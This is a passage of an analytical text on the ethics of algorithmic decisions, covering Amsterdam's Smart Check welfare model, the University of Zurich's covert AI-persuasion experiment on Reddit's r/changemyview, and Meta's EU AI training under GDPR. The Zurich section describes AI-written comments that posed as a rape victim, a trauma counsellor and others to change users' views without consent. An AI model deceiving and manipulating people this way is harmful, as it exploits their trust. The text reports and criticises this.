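The model arguably deserved stricter scrutiny than the caseworkers. A faulty model applies the same mistake to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers differ and may offset one another's prejudices. After the childcare scandal, it was also reasonable to make supporters of a new algorithm prove that it was safe. These reasons justify demanding more evidence about the model, but they don't justify failing to address the caseworkers' bias once the city had measured it.

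### The objection to the whole project

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare. It had up to 15 members, drawn from benefit recipients and groups that represented them. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to using an applicant's year of birth as a sign of risk, and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

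The city removed age and several other variables, then continued with the project. This met the objection about birth years, but the rest of the letter was about whether the city should score applicants for suspicion at all. A developer can change a setting that someone objects to, but no version of the model will satisfy someone who objects to the whole project.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, gives a useful way to tell the two apart. He asks whether the Broward County score would have been just if journalists had found no racial gap in its errors, since people would still disagree about locking someone up for a crime that hasn't happened. If the Amsterdam pilot had shown no gap between any groups, the council could still have objected to the use of personal data and the lack of democratic control. Narayanan thinks concern about unequal error rates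 has crowded out such questions. He would use fairness measures only to help diagnose problems in the whole system of decisions, never as targets for a model to meet.

Other people on benefits seem to share the council's attitude. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a survey in which offering recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

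The council's letter combined an appeal to fundamental rights, which works like a side constraint, with a complaint about disproportion, which belongs to balancing. Arithmetic supports the complaint. If 300 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it will flag 210 fraudulent applications and 485 others. About seven in ten of the people it flags will be innocent of fraud.

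This second argument has limits. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the 3% figure understates how many applications it could usefully flag. More than half of the caseworkers' investigations found nothing, so the same argument applies to them. The city collected little new information for the model, since most of the data came from the population register and the welfare department's own files. The stronger privacy complaint is that people gave the city this information to receive help, and the city would have used it to rank applicants by suspicion.

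### Biased caseworkers as a defence

The officials' best reply was that human selection is biased too. Their own tests supported this, and the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues implies that no caseworker could satisfy every measure of fairness either. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anyone who wanted to keep the caseworkers because they thought they were fairer would find Chen's question hard to answer.

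But the council had not defended the caseworkers. When the journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the council had always said the system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and officials' distrust of the people they served. The reply about human bias is relevant to someone choosing between the model and the caseworkers, but it does not address the objections of someone who wants neither.

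De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and said its members were afraid of another scandal. Given what had happened to the parents in the childcare case, that fear was a good reason to oppose the project.

De Zwart raised a related objection, that governments should not use people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour they can't predict. This objection applies better to the Broward County score than to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already contained an error. An investigator could verify that, even if the method of choosing whom to investigate was unfair.

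### Whether not building was an option

Officials were always prepared to stop if the tests went badly, and unlike many governments, they did. At each stage they asked whether Smart Check was accurate and fair enough to continue, but the published accounts contain no sign that they ever compared it with other uses of the same effort.

The timing made such a comparison less likely. By the time the Participation Council saw the plan, the city had been working on it for about two years. City councillors learned of it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt officials were informing the councillors instead of asking them to vote. She thought the project's many procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, which "you cannot put into a checkbox".

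A proper comparison would have included at least three alternatives. The city could have trained its caseworkers and kept checking them for bias. It could have chosen applications by lottery, which would on average flag the same share of every group and give all applicants who made no errors the same chance of a pointless investigation. But a lottery ignores warning signs, so most investigations would find nothing. Or the city could have investigated fewer people and hired more staff to help people in person, which IJmker and a colleague discussed as a better use of the money.

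De Zwart suggested an algorithm that instead looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It might be no more accurate than Smart Check and could also make uneven errors. But a person it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation, so the same error rate would do far less harm.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But the official reason for stopping was uncertainty about bias, so a future alderman with a more convincing bias test could reopen the question. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024, apparently for reasons unconnected with Smart Check. Under rules the City of Amsterdam (2025) has since adopted, a new council of welfare clients and their representatives may give advice without being asked, so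 it could object as the old one did.

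## The Zurich experiment on Reddit users without their consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on the social media site Reddit, to measure how well AI changes people's minds. They often posted under invented identities, and they told the forum only after the experiment had ended. Unlike Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who had a council that could object before the city tried its model on them, the forum's members had no chance to object beforehand. The researchers thought the knowledge was worth a small risk and that asking for consent would have spoiled the study.

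### What the researchers did

The forum has about 3.8 million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the member awards a "delta" for any comment that changes their mind. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers later admitted breaking them.

According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had been shadow-banned, which hides an account's posts from everyone else. The moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments.

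The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In one, the AI received only the member's post. In another, it also received the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which a separate model had inferred from the member's past posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher read every comment before it was posted. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

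Many comments also used invented identities or experiences. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the announcement by the forum's volunteer moderators, lists bots that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience.

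### What the results are worth

The draft gives these results:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using the post alone | 17% |
| AI, also using inferred personal traits | 18% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The draft's conclusion that AI surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness is stronger than the evidence. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that members had since deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is lower than any of the three AI rates in the table but still well above the human rate.

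The bots could also invent whatever experience suited the argument. Some human members surely lie too, but most people who have never counselled a trauma victim won't say that they have. The study therefore can't separate the effect of skilled arguing from the effect of false testimony.

Profiling was the most intrusive part of the design. The success rate was about one percentage point higher with it, but the margin of error on each rate was around six points, so the study was too small to show whether profiling helped.

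### The committee's advice and the researchers' defence

Swissinfo reports that a university ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024 along with three related studies, none of which used AI bots. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. It had no power to stop them. The draft nevertheless says that the committee "approved" the study. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

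The researchers had a serious defence. Earlier studies mostly paid people to talk to a chatbot, and people who know they are in an experiment may be harder or easier to persuade than people who don't. Propagandists won't ask for consent, so a realistic test of what they could do seems to need people who don't know they are being tested. The researchers added that members of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among 7,000. That is about 0.2% of comments, but this share doesn't measure the effect on the members who started the roughly 1,500 discussions where a bot replied.

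### How the forum, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025 and offered to debrief the members. The moderators said they would have refused permission and complained to the university. They asked for an apology, a promise that nobody would publish the results, and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' permission for such studies. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the importance of its findings.

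The moderators disclosed the experiment publicly on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) takes its title from a comment about the experiment by Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Within days the researchers decided not to publish.

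The university promised an investigation, stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. It later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to somebody else, and it left unclear who was responsible. The university never named the researchers. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who opposed the experiment, that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

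The dispute over publication shows that the result of balancing values can depend on the starting point. The university considered a single finished study whose harm was already done, so almost any useful finding would favour publishing it. The moderators asked what other researchers would do if this team were able to publish. Their question is the better one for setting policy, and it favours a fixed rule against publishing such results. But under that rule, outsiders can't properly check a claim about AI persuasion that had already made the news. Withdrawing the paper also didn't keep the comments themselves out of research, as Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis shows.

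### Consent as a side constraint

The researchers deceived at most a few thousand people, hoping to protect millions from worse deception by others. Anyone who treats consent as a side constraint must reject this trade-off, just as they must reject a sheriff's plan to stop a riot by executing an innocent man.

One reason for treating consent this way doesn't depend on the amount of harm. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to others, so people have to know about the risks even when these are low. By that reasoning, researchers who enrol people without asking are taking a service from them without permission.

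Few research ethicists think the constraint is absolute, however. The Belmont Report (1979), on which US research rules rest, grounds consent in respect for persons, but it lets researchers withhold information if this is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing. It warns them not to confuse disclosure that would invalidate the research with disclosure that would only be inconvenient.

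US regulations go further and allow a review board to waive consent altogether. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, quote four conditions from the 2009 version, all of which a study must meet:

1. it involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare;
3. the research could not practicably be done without the waiver;
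4. where appropriate, the subjects get further information afterwards.

The current version adds that a study using identifiable private information must be one that could not practicably be done without that information. These requirements did not bind researchers in Switzerland, but they are a good test of the researchers' argument.

The value of the research isn't one of the conditions for waiving consent. A board must consider that value when deciding whether to approve a study, but great value can't make up for a failed condition. The rules therefore treat consent as a constraint with stated exceptions, and the "high societal importance" the researchers appealed to isn't one of them.

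### The conditions applied one by one

**Minimal risk** means, roughly, no more risk than people face in daily life. Reddit users read strangers' made-up stories every day, and a bot that argues about teachers' pay probably does nobody any harm. But an abuse survivor who confides in a bot posing as a trauma counsellor may face a greater risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the "low risk" label in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers had checked what the comments contained, but that doesn't show how they affected readers. The study may have met this condition in most discussions but not in the most sensitive ones.

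The study fails the **rights and welfare** condition for waiving consent. Members had joined a forum that banned undisclosed AI and had reason to rely on the ban, which the researchers knowingly broke. That claim is more specific than a general right to be asked, which would prevent boards from ever granting a waiver. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University warned that the forum may no longer work if members can't trust that they are arguing with people. The regulations hardly cover this loss because they are written around individual subjects.

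**Practicability** is the researchers' best argument, because labeling the comments as a bot's would have defeated the purpose. But people can agree in advance to a study that may deceive them without being told when or how. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) consented to take part, talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, and learned about the incentive in a full debriefing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people gave informed consent but were not told whether their partner was human. Enough people may also be willing to agree to such studies. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that 87% of people on the recruitment site Prolific had agreed to possible deception, in many cases months before the experiment, so they were unlikely to have that possibility in mind during it.

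The closest comparison is a later study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), of 3,160 people who had signed up for a chatbot platform and were paid to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, like those in survey experiments, moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

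This supports the Zurich researchers' claim that artificial experiments can badly mislead and that realistic ones are worth having. It also weakens the other half of their argument, because Velez and colleagues ran a covert test over several weeks on people who had signed up and were paid to take part. The small effect doesn't carry over to Reddit, because four in ten people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, whereas members of r/changemyview post in order to be argued with. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so requiring consent would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic. But the condition is about whether research is practicable with consent, and a slight loss of realism doesn't make it impracticable.

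**Personal information** may not be a legal obstacle, since the members had posted publicly and mostly under pseudonyms. Beyond the law, whether the researchers needed it depends on what they were testing. Nobody can test whether profiling makes AI more persuasive without profiling someone. But the researchers didn't need profiles to find out whether AI is persuasive at all, and the comments written without them did about as well as those written with them.

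The study came closest to meeting the condition of **information afterwards**. The researchers disclosed the experiment and supplied a list of accounts, but most members learned of it, if at all, from the moderators' announcement more than a month later.

### Covert experiments that are easier to defend

A strict ban on experiments without consent would also end some research that most people approve of. To measure discrimination, economists send employers pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They don't ask the employers for consent, because an employer who knew about the test would behave better. Sen and colleagues note that some ethicists defend research without consent where the public interest is at stake. These job studies are a strong example of such research.

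Hiring audits that send employers fictitious applications differ from the Zurich experiment in more than the size of the benefit. An employer has power over applicants and a duty not to discriminate, so the public has some claim to check whether it meets that duty. The fictitious applications take only a few minutes to read. The members of r/changemyview held no such power, and the researchers tested their openness to changing their minds, a habit the forum exists to encourage.

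The Facebook study of emotional contagion, published in 2014, is a harder case. For a week in 2012, the company changed how many positive or negative posts almost 700,000 users saw, to find out whether this altered the mood of what they wrote. It did, very slightly. After an outcry, Facebook admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook was already using an algorithm to choose which posts people saw without knowing the effects, and that it would be odd to object only when the company tried to find out.

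That is a good argument about a company testing its own product, though it doesn't show that users had agreed. It does little to justify the Zurich experiment. Facebook rearranged real posts by people its users knew, whereas the Zurich researchers added invented people to a forum that belonged to others and whose rules forbade it. A reader of Retraction Watch tried to extend the defence by suggesting that the forum might already have been full of automated manipulation. Even if it was, the members still had a right to expect the rule to be followed, whether or not other people had broken it.

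### Three faults that critics run together

Some critics object that the researchers weighed consent against other values at all. Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, said that scientific curiosity doesn't legitimise deceiving and manipulating people in a public space, according to a press review by the University of Lausanne. On this view, the experiment would have been wrong even if its findings had been more important or its risks smaller. But critics who hold this view and still accept the fake job applications need to explain why.

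Someone willing to weigh consent against knowledge can still say that the researchers weighed them badly. They overrated the benefit, since laboratory experiments had already found AI more persuasive than most humans, as Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic. They also harmed people more than their question required, since they could have barred the bots from claiming any personal history, which would have made the results easier to interpret. And they left out harms to people outside the study. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) warns that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict public-interest research.

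The remaining fault is that the researchers decided by themselves whether the study's benefits justified running it without consent, when they stood to gain a striking paper if they said yes. This would have been wrong even if the study had been harmless and its results sound. Experiments discussed later show that people tend to pick criteria that favour what they already want. Good intentions do little to prevent this. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, felt violated by the experiment but thought the researchers meant well.

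The experiment's faults need different remedies. A better estimate of the risk would address the objection that the researchers weighed it badly, but not the objection that they needed consent. An independent committee could have prevented the avoidable harms, but only if it had the power to refuse the study. The university's promise to coordinate with online communities mainly addresses the problem of researchers deciding alone. Moderators can't consent on behalf of 3.8 million members, so their permission would not have replaced asking the people involved. But moderators could have refused, and the new policy will protect forums only if researchers have to accept a refusal.

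## Meta's AI training and the legitimate interests test in European law

The Zurich researchers decided that their study was valuable enough to go ahead without consent. European data protection law lets companies make a similar decision about using personal data, but only if they pass a test that weighs their interests against those of the people concerned. In May 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied on this test when it began training its AI models on European adults' public posts, and a German court refused to stop it.

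### The three steps of the test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of six legal grounds. Consent is one and "legitimate interests" is another. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), which represents the national regulators, stresses that none of the six ranks above the others. A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions:

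1. It has a legitimate interest, which can be purely commercial but must be clearly stated and real.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest, because no equally suitable method would intrude less on people's privacy.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned don't override its own.

Suppose a shop films its customers to catch thieves. Preventing theft is a legitimate interest if the shop has had thefts. The filming is necessary if locked cabinets wouldn't work as well. The balance then depends mainly on what customers can reasonably expect and how much the filming affects them, so the shop may be able to justify a camera above the till but not one in the changing room.

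The test closely resembles the proportionality test that Tsakyrakis attacked. Its wording favours the company in a tie, since people's interests must outweigh the company's. But if someone objects for reasons related to their own situation, the company must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. Anyone can refuse direct marketing without giving a reason.

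The company must be able to prove that it meets the conditions, so it normally writes an assessment before it starts, and also a data protection impact assessment if the risk to people is high. It must tell people which interests it relies on, but it doesn't have to publish either assessment.

Some limits apply however strong the company's interest is. The GDPR bans the processing of "special categories" of data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with exceptions that don't include legitimate interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids any restriction that violates the essence of a right. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to private life, so the court didn't have to weigh how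 useful the access was.

### The 2024 pause and the regulators' opinion

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises it because its European headquarters are in Ireland, about its AI training plans. In June, Meta announced that training would start on the 26th. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critique of the German rulings, recounts that the privacy group noyb asked regulators in 11 countries to intervene. noyb objected that Meta's new privacy policy also covered non-public data and gave users no effective right to be forgotten. The Irish regulator also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training.

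The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for a common European position. Morrissey's *Two can keep a secret* lists its questions: when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a developer can justify relying on legitimate interests, and what follows if a developer used personal data unlawfully. The Board answered in December with Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model, but CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* points out that this can't be the default ground, because the developer has to demonstrate that it passes all three steps of the test. The opinion did not decide whether Meta's plan passed.

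Meta went back to the Irish regulator with a revised plan. After consulting its counterparts in other countries, the regulator recommended further protections, and Meta responded with measures including an opt-out and the removal of some identifying details. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the measures worked. Meta announced a new start date, 27 May 2025.

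On 12 May a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta. The court refused it eleven days later, in a judgment the association has published. Because this was an urgent procedure, Meta only had to show that its factual claims were slightly more likely to be true than false.

### What the Cologne court weighed

Meta said it wanted to offer an AI assistant, adapted to regional customs, that could answer questions, help plan a holiday or draft a text. The court accepted this as a legitimate interest.

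On necessity, the association suggested that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify each item of data separately. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta persuaded the court it had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable. The court added that if legitimate interests can justify AI training at all, judges must not set conditions that no developer could meet. This argument is weaker than it looks because the Board had accepted only that some training could pass the test, and a project as large as Meta's might still fail.

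The court gave weight to several dangers for users. A model can memorise personal details and reproduce them for its many users. Nobody can fully explain how such a model works, and deleting someone's data after training is only partly possible. Adults and schools also post pictures of children, which could end up in the training data even though Meta excluded children's own accounts.

The court counted Meta's commercial interest and its need for large amounts of regional data in the company's favor. It gave that interest more weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a world leader in trustworthy AI. But it left out harms the finished model might cause, such as disinformation and manipulation, reasoning that they were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could sue over them separately. Europe's future leadership in AI was hardly more foreseeable, and a court that considers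 a technology's hoped-for public benefits ought to consider its likely public harms too.

The judges also found that users could expect Meta to train AI on their posts only from 26 June 2024, the starting date it had first announced. They therefore needed different reasons for different data:

| Data | Could the person expect it? | Could the person prevent it? | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
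| A user's own posts since 26 June 2024 | Yes | Yes | The user knew of Meta's plans and chose to post publicly |
| A user's own earlier posts | No | Yes | The user could object or make the posts private |
| Information about someone in another person's account | Not established | Not without the account holder | The safeguards left only a fairly small intrusion |

The finding about expectations lets a company benefit from announcing its plans, even if it then withdraws them. The court sensibly refused to let the industry's habit of scraping the web shape what people should expect, but it let Meta's own announcement do so. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, told the court he would have chosen 27 May 2025, the day the training was due to start. That date seems fairer to a user who kept posting after reading in 2024 that Meta had postponed its plans.

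### How much the safeguards protected

The court relied on three main safeguards. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could already find. It would remove certain identifiers. Meta also notified users by email and in its apps, and they then had about six weeks to object before training began.

According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, Meta removed identifiers including full names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank details and vehicle registration numbers, but did not hide faces in photographs. The court thought removing the identifiers would reduce the overall risk, which is probably true, though nobody claimed that it made the data anonymous.

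The opt-out was the most important safeguard for older posts, and Meta offered it on generous terms. As Barczentewicz points out in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, it was unconditional, whereas the GDPR normally lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. He also finds it inconsistent to demand consent from a company that can notify its users while accepting legitimate interests for developers who scrape strangers' data and can't easily notify anyone. This is a good argument against anyone who holds both views, but a critic could consistently reject both practices.

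However, a user's objection didn't cover what other people had posted about them. Suppose one user in ten objects, independently of what their friends do, and a woman posts a public photograph of herself and three friends who also use Facebook. There is a 90% chance that she hasn't objected and a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one of her friends has. About 24% of such photographs (0.9 × 0.27) would then be open to training despite an objection from somebody in them.

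Barczentewicz says non-users could also opt out, but Pesch found no way for them to object to the use of information in other people's accounts. The judges agreed that these people could not protect themselves, and that nobody could object to the use of posts from institutional accounts, such as school and business accounts.

### Sensitive data and the limits of a ban

The ban on processing special categories of data should have been harder for Meta to overcome, because commercial benefit can't override it. The Cologne judges accepted that the training data would include such information. In 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled, in another case about Meta, that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

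One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The judges applied it to users who had described their own health or politics in public posts. But nobody can waive this protection for someone else. If a man in Bonn writes in a public post that his aunt, who has never used Facebook, has had a stroke, the exception doesn't cover that information.

The court allowed Meta to use such information anyway. It held that when a developer isn't deliberately seeking sensitive data, the ban applies only once the person asks for the information to be removed. It took this idea from a 2019 ruling on search engines, and argued that reading the ban literally would make it impossible to train generative AI in Europe.

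The comparison with search engines is weak. The aunt can search for her own name, find the post and complain, but she has no practical way to discover that the post is in Meta's training data. If she does find out, it may be too late to remove the information from the model. The court's concern about consequences is more serious, because almost any large collection of human writing mentions somebody's health. But the legislature normally decides whether a fixed rule is too burdensome. The judges were unsure, and said a full trial might require them to refer the point to the Court of Justice.

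The court read another fixed rule just as narrowly. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was not "combining", because Meta did not link the two accounts of the same person. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told Pesch that the judges had said then that the plan would clearly break this rule.

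### Objections and the later case

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the Cologne decision "unbelievable", heise online reports. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found it convincing. Pesch's most important criticism is that the judges relied for evidence on a Meta product director's informal statements about whether the safeguards worked, and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. She also says that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training, although the risk to users depends heavily on what people can do with that model.

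Some of these faults come from the procedure, since no court can properly investigate a large AI project in eleven days. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that Meta's training was lawful and stronger evidence that the association had not shown an urgent need to stop it. It is nevertheless final as an interim decision, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied to another German court, in Schleswig, on 27 June 2025, a month after the training had begun. In August the judges dismissed the application without deciding whether the training was lawful. They said the matter was not urgent, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April.

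### The SyRI judgment

The District Court of The Hague treated missing evidence very differently in February 2020, when it struck down the legislation behind the Dutch welfare fraud detection system SyRI. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, tax, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

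In the SyRI case, the judges asked whether the law struck a fair balance under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They did not apply the legitimate interests test, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But they could not check the government's description of how SyRI worked, and the people it examined could not find out how it had used their data. The court also saw a risk that the system would discriminate, as the government had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. It concluded that the law violated the right to private life.

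Like the Cologne judges, the Dutch judges weighed competing interests, but they held the government's secrecy against it. The Cologne court counted the difficulty of explaining AI models in users' favour but did not treat it as decisive. The courts had reasons to differ, since SyRI singled out people for investigation, whereas Meta was not trying to learn anything about a particular user, and the Dutch court, unlike the Cologne court, had held a full trial. But the principle behind the SyRI judgment applies to companies too. If only one side can show how a system works and that side chooses not to, a court has no good reason to assume that the system is harmless.

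### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI, and would add a limited exception for special-category data that remains in training sets.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the developer would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally. A developer who found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

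noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the same text as making AI processing "automatically" lawful and calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The first claim goes too far, since the ground that developers would rely on includes the balancing test. But noyb is right that the wording would favour them. A judge who already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of a general aim in the AI Act would probably give it more if the GDPR itself mentioned AI. The Commission's draft had also promised an unconditional right to object. The Council's version refers to the ordinary right, under which a company can refuse, so it would guarantee users less than Meta offered them voluntarily in 2025.

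The proposed exception for sensitive data is easier to defend than the Cologne court's approach. It would reach a similar result through elected legislators, and it would require the developer to act on sensitive data it finds without waiting for the person concerned to complain. The proposal also suggests that lawmakers doubt whether the present ban allows such training, though they may only want to remove uncertainty.

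None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry groups complain the wider reform is too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

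### A company judging its own case

Critics of the legitimate interests test say that it makes a company the first to judge whether its own use of data is lawful. The company describes its interest, decides which alternatives are good enough, estimates the harm to other people and concludes that it may proceed. Its decision binds people who never hear about it. If the company relied on consent instead, it couldn't start using a person's data until that person agreed.

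Defenders reply that the company's assessment isn't final, because regulators and courts can review it and the company has the burden of proof. Meta's case partly supports them. Regulators' concerns delayed the training by eleven months, and the revised plan protected users better than the first one.

The dispute over Meta's advertising is further evidence that review can work. The General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes how regulators rejected Meta's argument that its contracts with users made personalised advertising necessary. In April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interests. That October the EDPB ordered a ban on processing that relied on either ground, and in December 2026 the court upheld it. Meta lost at the second step of the test because it had not shown that less intrusive methods would fail, and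 at the third because users could not reasonably have expected such use of their data without their consent.

But the same case shows how long a company can benefit from its own assessment. Meta relied on legitimate interests for about six months before the EDPB acted, and the court took another three years to confirm that the Board was right. Review also depends on someone finding out what the company is doing. Meta told the Irish regulator about its AI plans in advance, but Pesch notes that users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was already training its Grok model on their tweets.

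Delay does more harm in AI training than in advertising. A company that loses a case about advertising can stop using people's data to choose what they see, but one that loses a case about training may already have a finished model from which it can't fully remove anyone's posts. The Cologne judges were partly reassured by Meta's promise to leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. That is a poor substitute for a decision before training starts, and in 2025 the associations had six weeks to get one, between Meta's announcement and the start of training.

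## Ways to make a balance open and answerable

European law lets a company such as Meta keep its written balancing assessment private until a regulator or court asks for it. Outsiders who want to check a balance need to know, among other things, which options the company rejected and who made the choice. Data teams can provide this with methods that mostly need few resources and are fairly obvious, but it is less clear how well those methods work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know much more about what developers say they do than about what would change their decisions.

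Suppose a city wants to publish a map of last year's 40,000 ambulance calls so that volunteers can choose 60 sites for public defibrillators. An exact map would help the volunteers most, but it would also show neighbours which homes ambulances visit repeatedly.

### Testing whether the trade-off is real

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested the common assumption that a fairer model must be less accurate. It covered four settings where an organisation could help or inspect only some of the cases that needed attention.

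| Setting | What the model selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people for mental health outreach, to keep them out of jail | White and non-white residents |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings for safety inspections | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students old for their year, and others |
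| DonorsChoose, a US crowdfunding site | 1,000 classroom requests at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and less poor schools |

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of listed cases that really had the problem, such as a return to jail within a year. They considered a list fair if it included the same share of each group's real cases. The uncorrected models failed this test. In Kansas, white people who returned to jail were 50% more likely to be on the list than non-white people who did, and in El Salvador the gap reached 250%.

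To correct this, the researchers gave each group its own cutoff score and kept the list the same length. They chose the cutoffs using one period's data and tested them on the next period's. Fairness improved greatly, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, no more than chance would produce. A more complex method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did no better.

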